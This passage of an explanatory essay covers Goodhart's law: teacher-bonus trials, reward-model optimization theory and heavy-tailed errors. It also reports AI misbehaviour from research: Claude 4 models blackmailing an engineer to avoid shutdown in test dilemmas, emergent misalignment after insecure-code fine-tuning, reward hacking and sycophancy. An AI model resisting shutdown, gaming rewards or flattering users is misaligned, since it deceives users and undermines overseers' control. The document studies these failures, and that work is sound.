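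The bonus gave teachers only a small incentive to neglect other subjects or to cheat. If cutting science lessons raised a class's average score by 2 points, the teacher would earn 1,000 rupees, about 1% of annual salary. At ten times the bonus rate, the teacher would earn about 10% of salary for the same gain, and the reward for cheating would also be ten times as large. Muralidharan and Sundararaman warn that setting the bonus too high makes such distortions more likely, but they did not test larger bonuses.

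### A Kenyan programme with narrower gains

Glewwe and colleagues studied a programme in western Kenya in 1998 and 1999 that gave teachers prizes if their schools had high or improved scores on government exams. They randomly chose 50 of 100 primary schools to take part. To see whether pupils had learned anything beyond those exams, the charity running the programme also gave tests that did not affect the prizes.

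In Kenya, scores on the government exams rose by 0.14 SD in the second year, a borderline result. The estimated change on the charity's tests was −0.02 SD, with an implied interval from −0.14 to +0.11, which is a null result rather than a decline. The top of that interval is almost as large as the science gain in Andhra Pradesh, and the difference between the results on the two Kenyan exams was not statistically significant.

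Other evidence makes narrow coaching more likely. Schools in the programme held more test-preparation sessions, but teachers did not attend more often or change how they taught. The government exams were almost all multiple-choice, while the charity's second-year tests mostly used fill-in-the-blank questions. On the English test, pupils in the programme improved more on hard multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank ones.

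Glewwe and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the rise in schools' scores under the prize formula to more pupils taking the government exams. Pupils had to pay about $2 to sit the exams, and many did not take them. The formula gave absent pupils a score of 15 in most subjects, while someone guessing would typically get 25, so persuading an enrolled pupil to take the exam helped the school even if the pupil had learned nothing new.

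| | Andhra Pradesh | Western Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Who earned the reward | Individual teachers or whole schools | Whole schools |
| Form of reward | Cash for each point of improvement | Household goods for teachers in 24 winning schools |
| Average value per teacher each year | About 36% of a month's pay | About 15% of a month's pay |
| Rewarded tests | Mathematics and language | Government exams in seven subjects |
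| Unrewarded tests | Science and social studies | Mainly English and mathematics in another format |
| Teacher absence without the programme | 23% | About 20% |

The Kenyan value is an approximation, calculated by spreading the prizes over winning and losing schools. The unrewarded tests in India showed whether gains extended to other subjects, while those in Kenya showed whether gains also appeared on a different test of the same subjects.

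Differences in the rewards may explain why the results differed. An Indian teacher earned more for each additional point above the threshold, whereas a Kenyan school that improved but still missed the prizes got nothing. The Kenyan programme was also explicitly temporary, so teachers had little reason to work on learning that would take years to show. Low initial effort cannot explain the different results, since teachers in both places were often absent.

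Glewwe and colleagues suggest that weak rewards for a whole school may encourage low-effort ways of raising the score, while stronger rewards for individual teachers may encourage lasting learning. The small science gain under India's group bonuses fits this explanation, but the two programmes differed in too many ways to isolate the cause. Glewwe and colleagues also say that some of the Indian gains in unrewarded subjects may have come from better test technique.

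## Why an omitted quality can rise with the measure

Teacher bonuses for mathematics and language scores also raised science scores in Andhra Pradesh, while Anthropic's reward model for helpfulness learned to prefer harmful replies. The results differed because the omitted qualities, science and harmlessness, were connected differently to what raised the score. For language models, a theorem describes this connection exactly under simplifying assumptions.

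### How training reweights answers

Shapira and colleagues developed the theorem to explain sycophancy, but it applies to any quality that someone can rate with a number. For a single prompt, the starting model gives each possible answer $y$ with some probability, and the reward model assigns it a reward $r(y)$. Let $g(y)$ be the answer's rating on the omitted quality, for example 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

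As in Cho and colleagues' proof about safety, fully optimized training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, here $e^{\beta r(y)}$, and then rescales. But $\beta$ is now the inverse of the KL penalty's strength, so a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimization. The average of $g$ changes by

$$\Delta g = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}],$$

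where the covariance and the average $\mathbb{E}$ are taken over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if answers with an above-average $g$ also tend to have an above-average weight. Since $Z$ is always positive, the sign of the covariance decides whether the omitted quality rises or falls. When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change is approximately

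$$\Delta g \approx \beta \operatorname{Cov}(g, r).$$

Suppose a model's answers to a question can be true or false and clear or unclear. The reward is 1 for a clear answer and 0 for an unclear one, whether or not the answer is true. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the weight of each clear answer by about 2.72.

| Answer | Share before training | Reward | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
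| True and clear | 40% | 1 | 58.5% |
| True and unclear | 10% | 0 | 5.4% |
| False and clear | 10% | 1 | 14.6% |
| False and unclear | 40% | 0 | 21.5% |

The share of true answers rises from 50% to 64%, although the reward doesn't depend on truth. The formula gives the same rise, because the covariance (about 0.258) divided by $Z$ (about 1.859) is about 0.139. The approximation for small $\beta$ gives 0.15, which is close, but at $\beta = 2$ it gives 0.30 when the actual rise is 0.23.

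In this example, the share of true answers can't exceed 80%, however large $\beta$ becomes. Training makes clear answers more common, but 80% of them are still true, because true and false clear answers get the same reward. If the false answers had been the clearer ones, with the percentages swapped, the same training would have lowered the share of true answers from 50% to 36%.

For qualities that an answer either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues rewrite the formula as

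$$\Delta g = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that have the quality, $m_1$ is their average weight, and $m_0$ is the average weight of the others. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when half the answers have the quality, but only about 0.02 when 98% do. Mild optimization therefore has little effect on a quality that nearly every answer already has. Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy. If a model is confident of the correct answer whatever the user believes, it rarely agrees with a false belief in the first place, and training has little agreement to amplify.

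Best-of-*n* sampling works similarly, except that an answer's weight depends on how its reward ranks among the model's possible answers. In the example, keeping the clearer of two answers raises the share of true answers to 65%, and keeping the clearest of four raises it to 76%, but it still can't exceed 80%.

A developer can estimate the covariance before training by collecting answers from the starting model, scoring them with the reward model and having someone rate them for the omitted quality. Shapira and colleagues made this kind of measurement for sycophancy. On a nontrivial share of test prompts, answers that agreed with a user's false belief earned more reward on average than answers that corrected it, and this difference predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. They also derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops sycophancy from increasing, a penalty on agreement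 that makes the objective less partial.

### Selecting answers and changing them

In the four-answer example, training for clarity can make true answers more common even if neither quality causes the other. Training chooses among answers the model could already give, and the clear ones are more often true. If training selected only the clear answers, 80% of the answers would be true. If an editor instead rewrote every unclear answer in plain language without changing its content, all the answers would still be clear, but only 50% would be true.

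A patient who uses published ratings to choose a highly rated hospital also gets whatever else tends to go with a high rating. A hospital trying to raise its own rating, however, may change only the care that the rating covers.

Training a real language model involves some of both. It makes good existing answers more common, but it also changes the model's parameters, so the model may begin to give answers that were previously very rare, such as false ones in an exceptionally clear style. Once someone can change the score directly, what happens to the omitted quality depends on why the two are correlated, and there are four main possible reasons.

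| Why the score and the quality go together | Whether the quality rises when someone pushes up the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The quality helps cause the score | Only if improving the quality is an attractive way to raise the score | Content quality and return visits to social media |
| A shared cause affects both | Only if the score rises through that cause | Management and care in nursing homes |
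| The score's improvement causes the quality | Usually, if the improvement is real | Reading and science in Andhra Pradesh; waits and deaths in England |
| The two are merely correlated | No | Facebook's spread and well-being across countries |

When an omitted quality helps raise the score, an optimizer may improve that quality or find an easier way to raise the score. A platform has a reason to show less clickbait if it wants users to return, but if it wants longer visits, it can show content that leaves users wanting more. If an hour of reading practice adds 2 points to a mathematics score and an hour of drilling adds 3, a school that cares only about the score will choose drilling.

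An omitted quality can rise with the measure when both have the same cause. Better management in a nursing home may help staff prevent both the problems that the government publishes and those it doesn't. But a home that improves its published figures by leaving falls unrecorded has not changed its management, so there is no reason to expect its other care to improve. A shared cause can also help one omitted quality and harm another. Early assistant models became better at following instructions, which probably explains why Anthropic's large models wrote better code. It also explains why InstructGPT became more toxic when a prompt asked for offensive language.

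Omitted qualities are safest when improving the score causes them to improve too. If a hospital is scored on waiting times, for example, treating emergency patients faster helps them whatever the hospital's reason for hurrying, as long as the wait really is shorter and the hospital hasn't saved time by skipping necessary tests.

Two things are merely correlated when their association comes from something the optimizer does not change, from how people chose the data, or from chance. If rising incomes explain why people reported slightly better lives as Facebook spread, signing up more users would not make people happier.

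Random assignment can show that a programme caused an improvement without showing how. The lottery in Andhra Pradesh did not show whether science scores rose because students read better or because teachers put more effort into every subject. The difference matters to anyone who wants to repeat the result, because a reading programme run by volunteers should also raise science scores if better reading was responsible, but might not if the teachers' extra effort was.

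### Tasks that compete for effort or support each other

Economists usually explain that workers neglect unrewarded tasks because rewarded ones compete for their effort. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses teachers as one of its main examples. Critics of paying teachers for test scores feared that teachers would give up encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills that tests cover.

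In their model, a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills, which a test measures imperfectly, and effort $t_2$ into higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The teacher puts some effort into thinking skills even without extra pay, and stops when further effort would become a burden. Two quantities determine what a bonus for basic skills does to this unpaid effort. $C_{12}$ is how much an extra unit of effort on basic skills adds to the burden of further effort on thinking skills, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly that burden grows as the teacher does more work on thinking skills. Their conditions imply that each extra unit of rewarded effort changes unrewarded effort by

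$$-\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

If $C_{22}$ is 1 and $C_{12}$ is 0.5, the two tasks compete, and the teacher does half a unit less work on thinking skills for each extra unit on basic skills. If $C_{12}$ is −0.5, the tasks support each other, and the teacher does half a unit more of this unrewarded work. For example, a teacher who marks more arithmetic homework may notice which pupils reason badly and find it easier to help them.

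The best bonus rate depends on the same ratio. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive it as

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + \rho\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the school of an extra unit of effort on each task, $C_{11}$ is how quickly the burden of teaching basic skills grows, $\rho$ is the teacher's dislike of risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the test scores. The denominator lowers the bonus when scores are noisy. If both tasks are worth 1 and the test has no noise, the best rate is 0.5 when the tasks compete as in the first case, and 1.5 when they support each other as in the second. If they compete strongly enough and thinking skills are valuable enough, the formula gives a negative rate. The school would then do best to discourage work on basic skills, although it values them.

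Much of the paper uses a special case in which the burden on a worker depends only on total effort across all tasks. Extra effort on one task then makes effort on all the others more burdensome. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder renovating a home. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail. The builder doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours and, on a fixed wage, will divide them as the owner asks. Any bonus for speed leads the builder to put all effort into speed. Because the model assumes that a job done without any attention to detail is worthless, the owner should pay a fixed wage.

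This result is a strong version of the degradation thesis, but it follows from the assumption that effort is interchangeable between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that under this assumption, a higher reward for one task must draw attention away from the others. In their general model, it can instead increase attention to the others, so we can't tell from economic theory whether unrewarded work will suffer. That depends on the tasks, and the results differed between English family doctors and teachers in Andhra Pradesh.

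An omitted quality can also improve even when people put less effort into it. Suppose each extra unit of effort on reading takes $k$ units away from science lessons, but adds $s$ to pupils' science results because they understand their textbooks better. If a unit of science teaching adds 1 to those results, they change by $s - k$ in total. With $s = 0.4$ and $k = 0.1$, each extra unit of effort on reading raises science results by 0.3, although it reduces science teaching. This may have happened in Andhra Pradesh.

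Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A school could then pay its mathematics teacher for scores without tempting anyone to neglect creative writing. This protects unmeasured work when tasks compete, but it may lose a benefit when they support each other. If pupils do better in science because they read better, that improvement should continue when different teachers take the two subjects, but an improvement that came from one teacher's preparation serving both subjects should disappear.

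### The angle between what is rewarded and what is valued

George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) represents the mismatch between a measure and a goal as the angle between two arrows. One arrow represents how each activity a worker can choose affects the measure, and the other represents how each activity affects what the employer values. If the arrows point in the same direction, rewarding the measure encourages the right mix of activities. The larger the angle between them, the more of the worker's effort goes into the wrong activities.

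The same geometry works for a single omitted quality. Suppose a teacher can spend more effort on explaining or on drilling with old test papers. A unit of explaining raises understanding by 3, and a unit of drilling lowers it by 1 because pupils get bored. If the two activities do not compete, and their costs rise at the same steady rate, a small bonus for test scores increases each activity in proportion to its effect on the score. The results depend on the kind of test:

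| Score gain from a unit of explaining | Score gain from a unit of drilling | Angle | Change in score | Change in understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 45° | +5 | +5 |
| 1 | 3 | 90° | +10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 94° | +17 | −1 |

An omitted quality rises if the angle is less than 90° and falls if it is more. With the first test, the teacher adds 2 units of explaining and 1 of drilling, so understanding rises by $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 1 = 5$. The test that is easiest to drill for produces the largest rise in scores, so a school that judged its bonus scheme by scores alone would prefer the test that reduced understanding.

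In the simplest version of Baker's model, which has no risk, the best bonus achieves only $\cos^2\theta$ of the benefit a perfect measure would allow, where $\theta$ is the angle. That is half the benefit at 45° and none at 90°. It may therefore be best to give even a very precise measure little weight in a worker's pay if it rewards the wrong activities.

The covariance theorem has the same form. When $\beta$ is small, the change in an omitted quality depends on its correlation with the reward. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two variables after subtracting their averages. In the four-answer example, the correlation between truth and clarity is 0.6, so the angle is 53°.

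But Baker's angle depends on the effects of activities a worker can choose, whereas a correlation in past records may have other causes. Across a country, test scores and understanding may be closely correlated because both depend on pupils' families. Schools can't change families, and if drilling is their easiest way to raise scores, the angle could still be 90° or more. This is one way Goodhart's law can arise.

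### Shared causes in language models

The covariance theorem treats each prompt separately, so it cannot explain how training on one kind of prompt changes a model's answers to another. It predicts no change on a question where every possible reply earns the same reward. But after Shi and colleagues rewarded models for solving mathematics problems, the models also stopped admitting ignorance on unanswerable questions about the world, so some general tendency must have carried over.

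Such transfer can also be harmful. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples instead asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

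A popular explanation is that a language model has learned to write as a wide range of characters, or personas, and that training changes which one it tends to adopt. The persona would then be a shared cause of behaviour in very different situations.

As a simplified example, suppose a model writes as a careful assistant 90% of the time and as a malicious one 10% of the time. The careful assistant leaves security holes in 5% of its code and the malicious one in 90%. If training favours only code with holes, the two personas' shares become proportional to $0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.045$ and $0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.09$, so the malicious persona's share rises from 10% to 67%. If that persona gives hostile replies to half of unrelated questions and the careful one never does, hostile replies rise from 5% to 33%.

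Now suppose the users ask for insecure code for a class, and both personas supply it 90% of the time. Training on the same code then leaves the personas' shares unchanged, and hostile replies stay at 5%.

OpenAI found more direct evidence for a shared cause inside the models. Certain internal patterns, which the researchers call "misaligned persona" features, became more active in models with emergent misalignment. Strengthening the most influential pattern made a model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. This is much better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the proposed cause and then observed the behaviour. Some of the reasoning models also mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

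A small amount of further fine-tuning could reverse the misalignment, even with data unrelated to the original bad examples, which suggests that good behaviour can spread in the same way. But the reversal may be incomplete. Qureshi, summarizing a podcast interview with Evans, describes tests of three remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, corrective fine-tuning, and prompts that gave an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour. The models then seemed almost entirely well behaved in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returned when prompts resembled the original training material. The remedies may have made the models behave well in most situations without removing their tendency to misbehave.

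Evans currently guesses that personas account for most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in models. But he allows that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, may come from a motivation that is not fully part of the assistant persona. If so, improving the persona might not stop reward hacking.

### When good behaviour carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good behaviour spreads in Anthropic's models. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was that safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools. They suggest that where safety training gave too little guidance, the model fell back on what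 it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas similar to those in the test, using examples in which the assistant always declined to do the harmful thing. They then tried examples in which it also explained its ethical reasons. Finally, they used quite different examples, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

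| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Declining with ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Larger set, with ethical reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users in dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test, even though the examples were all conversations in which the assistant never had to decide what to do on its own behalf. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, while training on test-like dilemmas brought little improvement outside the test.

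The quality of the advice mattered much more than its subject. Claude produced the advice by drafting each response and then rewriting it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewriting, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less than with no training on dilemmas.

The idea of personas suggests why reasons might help. An assistant may decline to blackmail someone because it cares about the harm, or simply because it sticks to its assigned task. Both kinds of assistant act the same way, so training on the action alone does little to favour one over the other. But the first kind is much more likely to explain why blackmail is wrong. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' hypothesis that the advice teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, though they acknowledge that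 they don't fully understand why their methods work.

Training the model to give users good advice also improved its own conduct, which the training did not directly target. This is a weaker example of a partial objective improving an omitted quality, because Anthropic chose the training material to improve that conduct and based it on a document describing good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues also developed the advice examples after trying other data on the same tests, so the result on the broader assessment is more informative than the fall to 1%.

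Training on documents had a similar effect. A large collection of texts about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. That training encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents, so the experiment does not show whether the benefits would survive rewards for bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in that case.

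What a model learns from good examples also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents described different specifications. The same rewarded behaviour can therefore generalise differently, depending on what the model already associates with it.

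Improvements generalized more narrowly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not optimized for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results show that the methods did more than raise scores on particular benchmarks. But the tests covered only the problems that the agents had set out to fix, so they are weaker evidence about whether fixing deception would improve some unrelated behaviour.

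Anthropic's own experience is a reason for caution. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He wrote this in December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues wrote, and by then Anthropic's newer models had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems.

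Lindsey's view is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, because most of what they tried first also generalized poorly. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone there. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test could not have told whether training had changed a shared cause or only the behaviour on that test.

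## Whether the gains survive stronger optimization

In the four-answer example, training for clarity raised the share of true answers from 50% to 64%. Stronger training could only have raised it further, because no answer earned a reward above 1. If a rare false answer earns a much higher reward, mild training still makes a model more truthful, but strong training makes it almost always wrong.

### A rare answer with a very high reward

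Suppose one in a thousand of the starting model's answers is false but earns a reward of 4 because it contains a phrase that the reward model greatly overrates. The share of false, unclear answers falls by 0.1 percentage points to make room for these, and nothing else changes. As before, training multiplies each answer's weight by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, and a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimization.

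| $\beta$ | Average reward | Share of the rare answer | Share of true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 2.9% | 62% |
| 2 | 2.18 | 42% | 43% |
| 3 | 3.81 | 94% | 5% |

At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the weight of a clear answer by about 2.7 and that of the rare answer by 55. At $\beta = 3$, it multiplies them by about 20 and 163,000.

Tests at low optimization strength would give a developer little reason to worry. The covariance between truth and reward in the starting model, which predicts the effect of mild training, is 0.148, compared with 0.150 without the rare answer. A sample of 100 answers would not include the rare answer about 90% of the time. Truth improves until $\beta$ is about 1.2, then falls below its starting level before $\beta$ reaches 2. The average reward eventually rises above 1, which clear answers alone could not achieve, but only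 after truth has started to fall.

Best-of-*n* sampling shows the same pattern. When the highest-scoring of 10 answers is kept, it is true 79% of the time. This falls to 72% with 100 answers and to 29% with 1,000, because a sample of 1,000 usually includes the rare answer.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose every answer of one kind earns a reward of 1, while a fraction $\eta$ of answers of a second kind earn $R$ and the rest earn nothing. Mild training favours the first kind if $\eta R < 1$, but strong enough training favours the second kind if $R > 1$, however small $\eta$ is.

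### Tails of the goal and of the error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same problem for any measure that equals the true goal plus an error,

$$M = G + \xi.$$

They represent stronger optimization by keeping only options whose $M$ exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. The effect on $G$ depends largely on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Under a bell curve, a value six standard deviations above average is over a million times rarer than a value three above. In a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law, doubling the size of an error might make it only eight times rarer, however large it already is.

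Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, name three outcomes:

- *Benign*: among the selected options, the measure loses its correlation with the goal, but the goal still rises toward its maximum.
- *Weak*: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: the goal falls to its minimum.

The 2024 paper calls the effect strong when the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. If the goal improves and then loses only part of that gain, the effect can therefore be strong under the 2024 definition but weak under the 2025 one.

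| Goal | Error | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve with a smaller spread | Keeps rising (benign) |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to its starting average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising, and the measure becomes nearly perfect |
| Exponential | Power law, larger when the goal is low | Falls to its minimum (strong) |

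In the second row, the goal levels off at about 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, and at about 0.58 if it is 1. In the third row, an option with an extreme score almost certainly has a huge error. Since that error is unrelated to quality, the selected options end up no better than ones picked at random.

The last row differs because the error depends on the goal. Bad options have the largest errors, so selecting for high scores selects for bad options. Here a *thinner* error tail makes the goal fall faster, because very large errors then occur almost only when the goal is very low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the goal has no minimum, the damage can be unlimited even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

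Dependence can also do harm without heavy tails. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, a high threshold $m$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

With $a=2$, $b=1$ and $c=0$, two-thirds of the gain in the measure is a gain in the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that this fraction is positive. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, which violates that assumption, the fraction is −0.25, so the goal gets steadily worse as the measure rises. A school where drilling raises scores a lot and crowds out understanding could be in this position.

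Strong selection on a measure can be counterproductive even when the measure correlates highly with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for errors with thick power-law tails. At a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995 under this rule.

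El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose users' tastes drift toward whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimated this drift, but its correlation with true satisfaction was still 0.8. Among 100,000 settings of the recommender, the highest true score was 56,539, while the setting that scored highest on the measure had a true score of 986. They do not offer this toy model as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows that a fairly good measure can fail badly when a search is large.

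### Why a KL penalty may not prevent the decline

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to solve the problem when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, even though moving a model toward extremely rare answers should incur a large penalty.

Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Then one in a trillion of the starting model's replies has an error above 10,000. If training raises that to one in a thousand and changes nothing else, the average reward rises by at least about 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats. If training instead makes one reply in 100,000 have an error above a million, the reward rises by as much and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. In both cases, almost all replies are the same as before, so true quality has hardly changed.

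If errors had a light tail, with probability $e^{-t}$ of exceeding $t$, either change would require about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise quality by any amount.

Most of the evidence from two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, pointed to light tails. For example, scores for 16,000 pieces of text from a chat model were roughly bell-shaped. A search for inputs with unusually high rewards also found only small gains. Producing the best input 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search could not cover every possible input, so heavier tails may exist.

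These findings don't explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors in reward models depend on quality, as in the last row of the table above. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

The theorem shows that bad low-divergence models exist, but not that training will find them. Limiting the reward rules them out, and the pass-or-fail check in verifiable-reward training sets such a limit. Under that check, no answer in the five-answer example could earn 4. But a model can still learn a shortcut that passes the check and use it every time.

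### Slack and shared resources

Slack is unused room for improvement, which lets two qualities improve together before they compete. For example, Indian teachers who were at school but not teaching could add mathematics lessons without cutting science.

An example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows what happens when the slack runs out. A recommender's designers care about four qualities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, but the measure counts only the first two. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four qualities can add up to at most 100. Suppose the measured qualities each start at 2 and the omitted ones at 6.

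| Stage | Each measured quality | Each omitted quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Slack used up | 3.7 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Highest total | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Measure at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Nothing has to get worse until the slack runs out. The omitted qualities then start to fall, but total value keeps rising for a while because the measured qualities gain more than the omitted ones lose. Someone who tracked only total value would therefore notice the decline in omitted qualities late.

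Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of decline is unavoidable under five conditions:

- The measure never changes and leaves out at least one quality that people care about.
- All the qualities draw on a shared limit, so having more of any one uses up some of it.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, for example because each quality has diminishing returns.
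- The optimizer pushes the measure as high as it can go.
- At least one omitted quality can fall far enough.

Complete optimization pushes total value below any given level if an omitted quality can fall low enough. In the table, that quality cannot fall below zero, so the total stops falling at 14.1.

The school, hospital and social media cases break at least one of these conditions. Nobody pushed the measure to its maximum in Andhra Pradesh, where the bonus was small, or in English emergency departments, which after 2010 had to treat only 95% of patients in time. English family doctors earned nothing for improving past the top payment threshold. Social media platforms keep changing their ranking formulas. In some cases, there was also a limit to how far the omitted quality could fall. Even if a school dropped its science lessons, pupils would keep whatever science they learned by reading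 better.

The early assistant models avoided the problem in similar ways. OpenAI limited how much training could change InstructGPT, then added text prediction to the objective to recover lost skills. These cases therefore do not contradict the theorem, which does not predict failure at the strength of optimization used.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid the decline by updating the measure. At each stage, their method rewards the qualities that add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, those are the two measured qualities until all four reach 5, when people should stop or change the measure. The method works only if the optimizer wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't prevent them from changing the objective.

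### Stronger training of language models

To find the point where Anthropic's reward models became unreliable, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized assistants against one model and used the other only to check the results. In the run they highlight, the two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the one used for checking, which suggests that the assistant was exploiting errors in the training model. Larger reward models were more robust.

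In the five-answer example, this check would catch the overrated phrase if the error came from a quirk in one half of the data. If people overrated the phrase, both reward models would make the same mistake. Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive for this reason. The gap between the scores also does not show that quality fell, since the assistant could still have been improving, but more slowly than its training score.

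They addressed this by updating the objective roughly every week, collecting comparisons of replies from their latest assistants and training new reward models and assistants. In a controlled test with the same amount of data, people clearly preferred the assistant whose training had included these newer comparisons. But predicting people's preferences also got harder as replies improved. The reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between replies from the early models and 67% of those between replies from the latest ones.

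Changing the objective can also suddenly reverse an effect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, the explanation given for such incidents is that short-term preference signals had too much weight. Suppose an agreeable but wrong answer scores 1 point lower than a correct one on the main reward and 2 points higher on users' immediate approval. If approval has a weight of 0.4, the correct answer scores 0.2 higher overall, but at a weight of 0.6 the wrong answer does. Sycophancy would then increase even if the developer trained the model no harder than before, and harder training would amplify it.

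### Years of tuning to one benchmark

The best evidence that a measure can survive long optimization comes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used to compare image classifiers. For almost a decade, researchers had adjusted their models to do well on the same test images, so their progress might have come partly from adapting to those particular images.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's original procedure to collect 10,000 new test photographs. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on these, but their ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, an influential early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Across all the models, each point gained on the old test corresponded to a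 gain of about 1.1 points on the new one.

If researchers had mainly been exploiting the old images, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) also attributes most of the drop to differences between the image sets. A study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle, cited in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), found little severe overfitting from repeated use of leaderboards. The study compared the public rankings that competitors could see with final rankings on separate data, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026).

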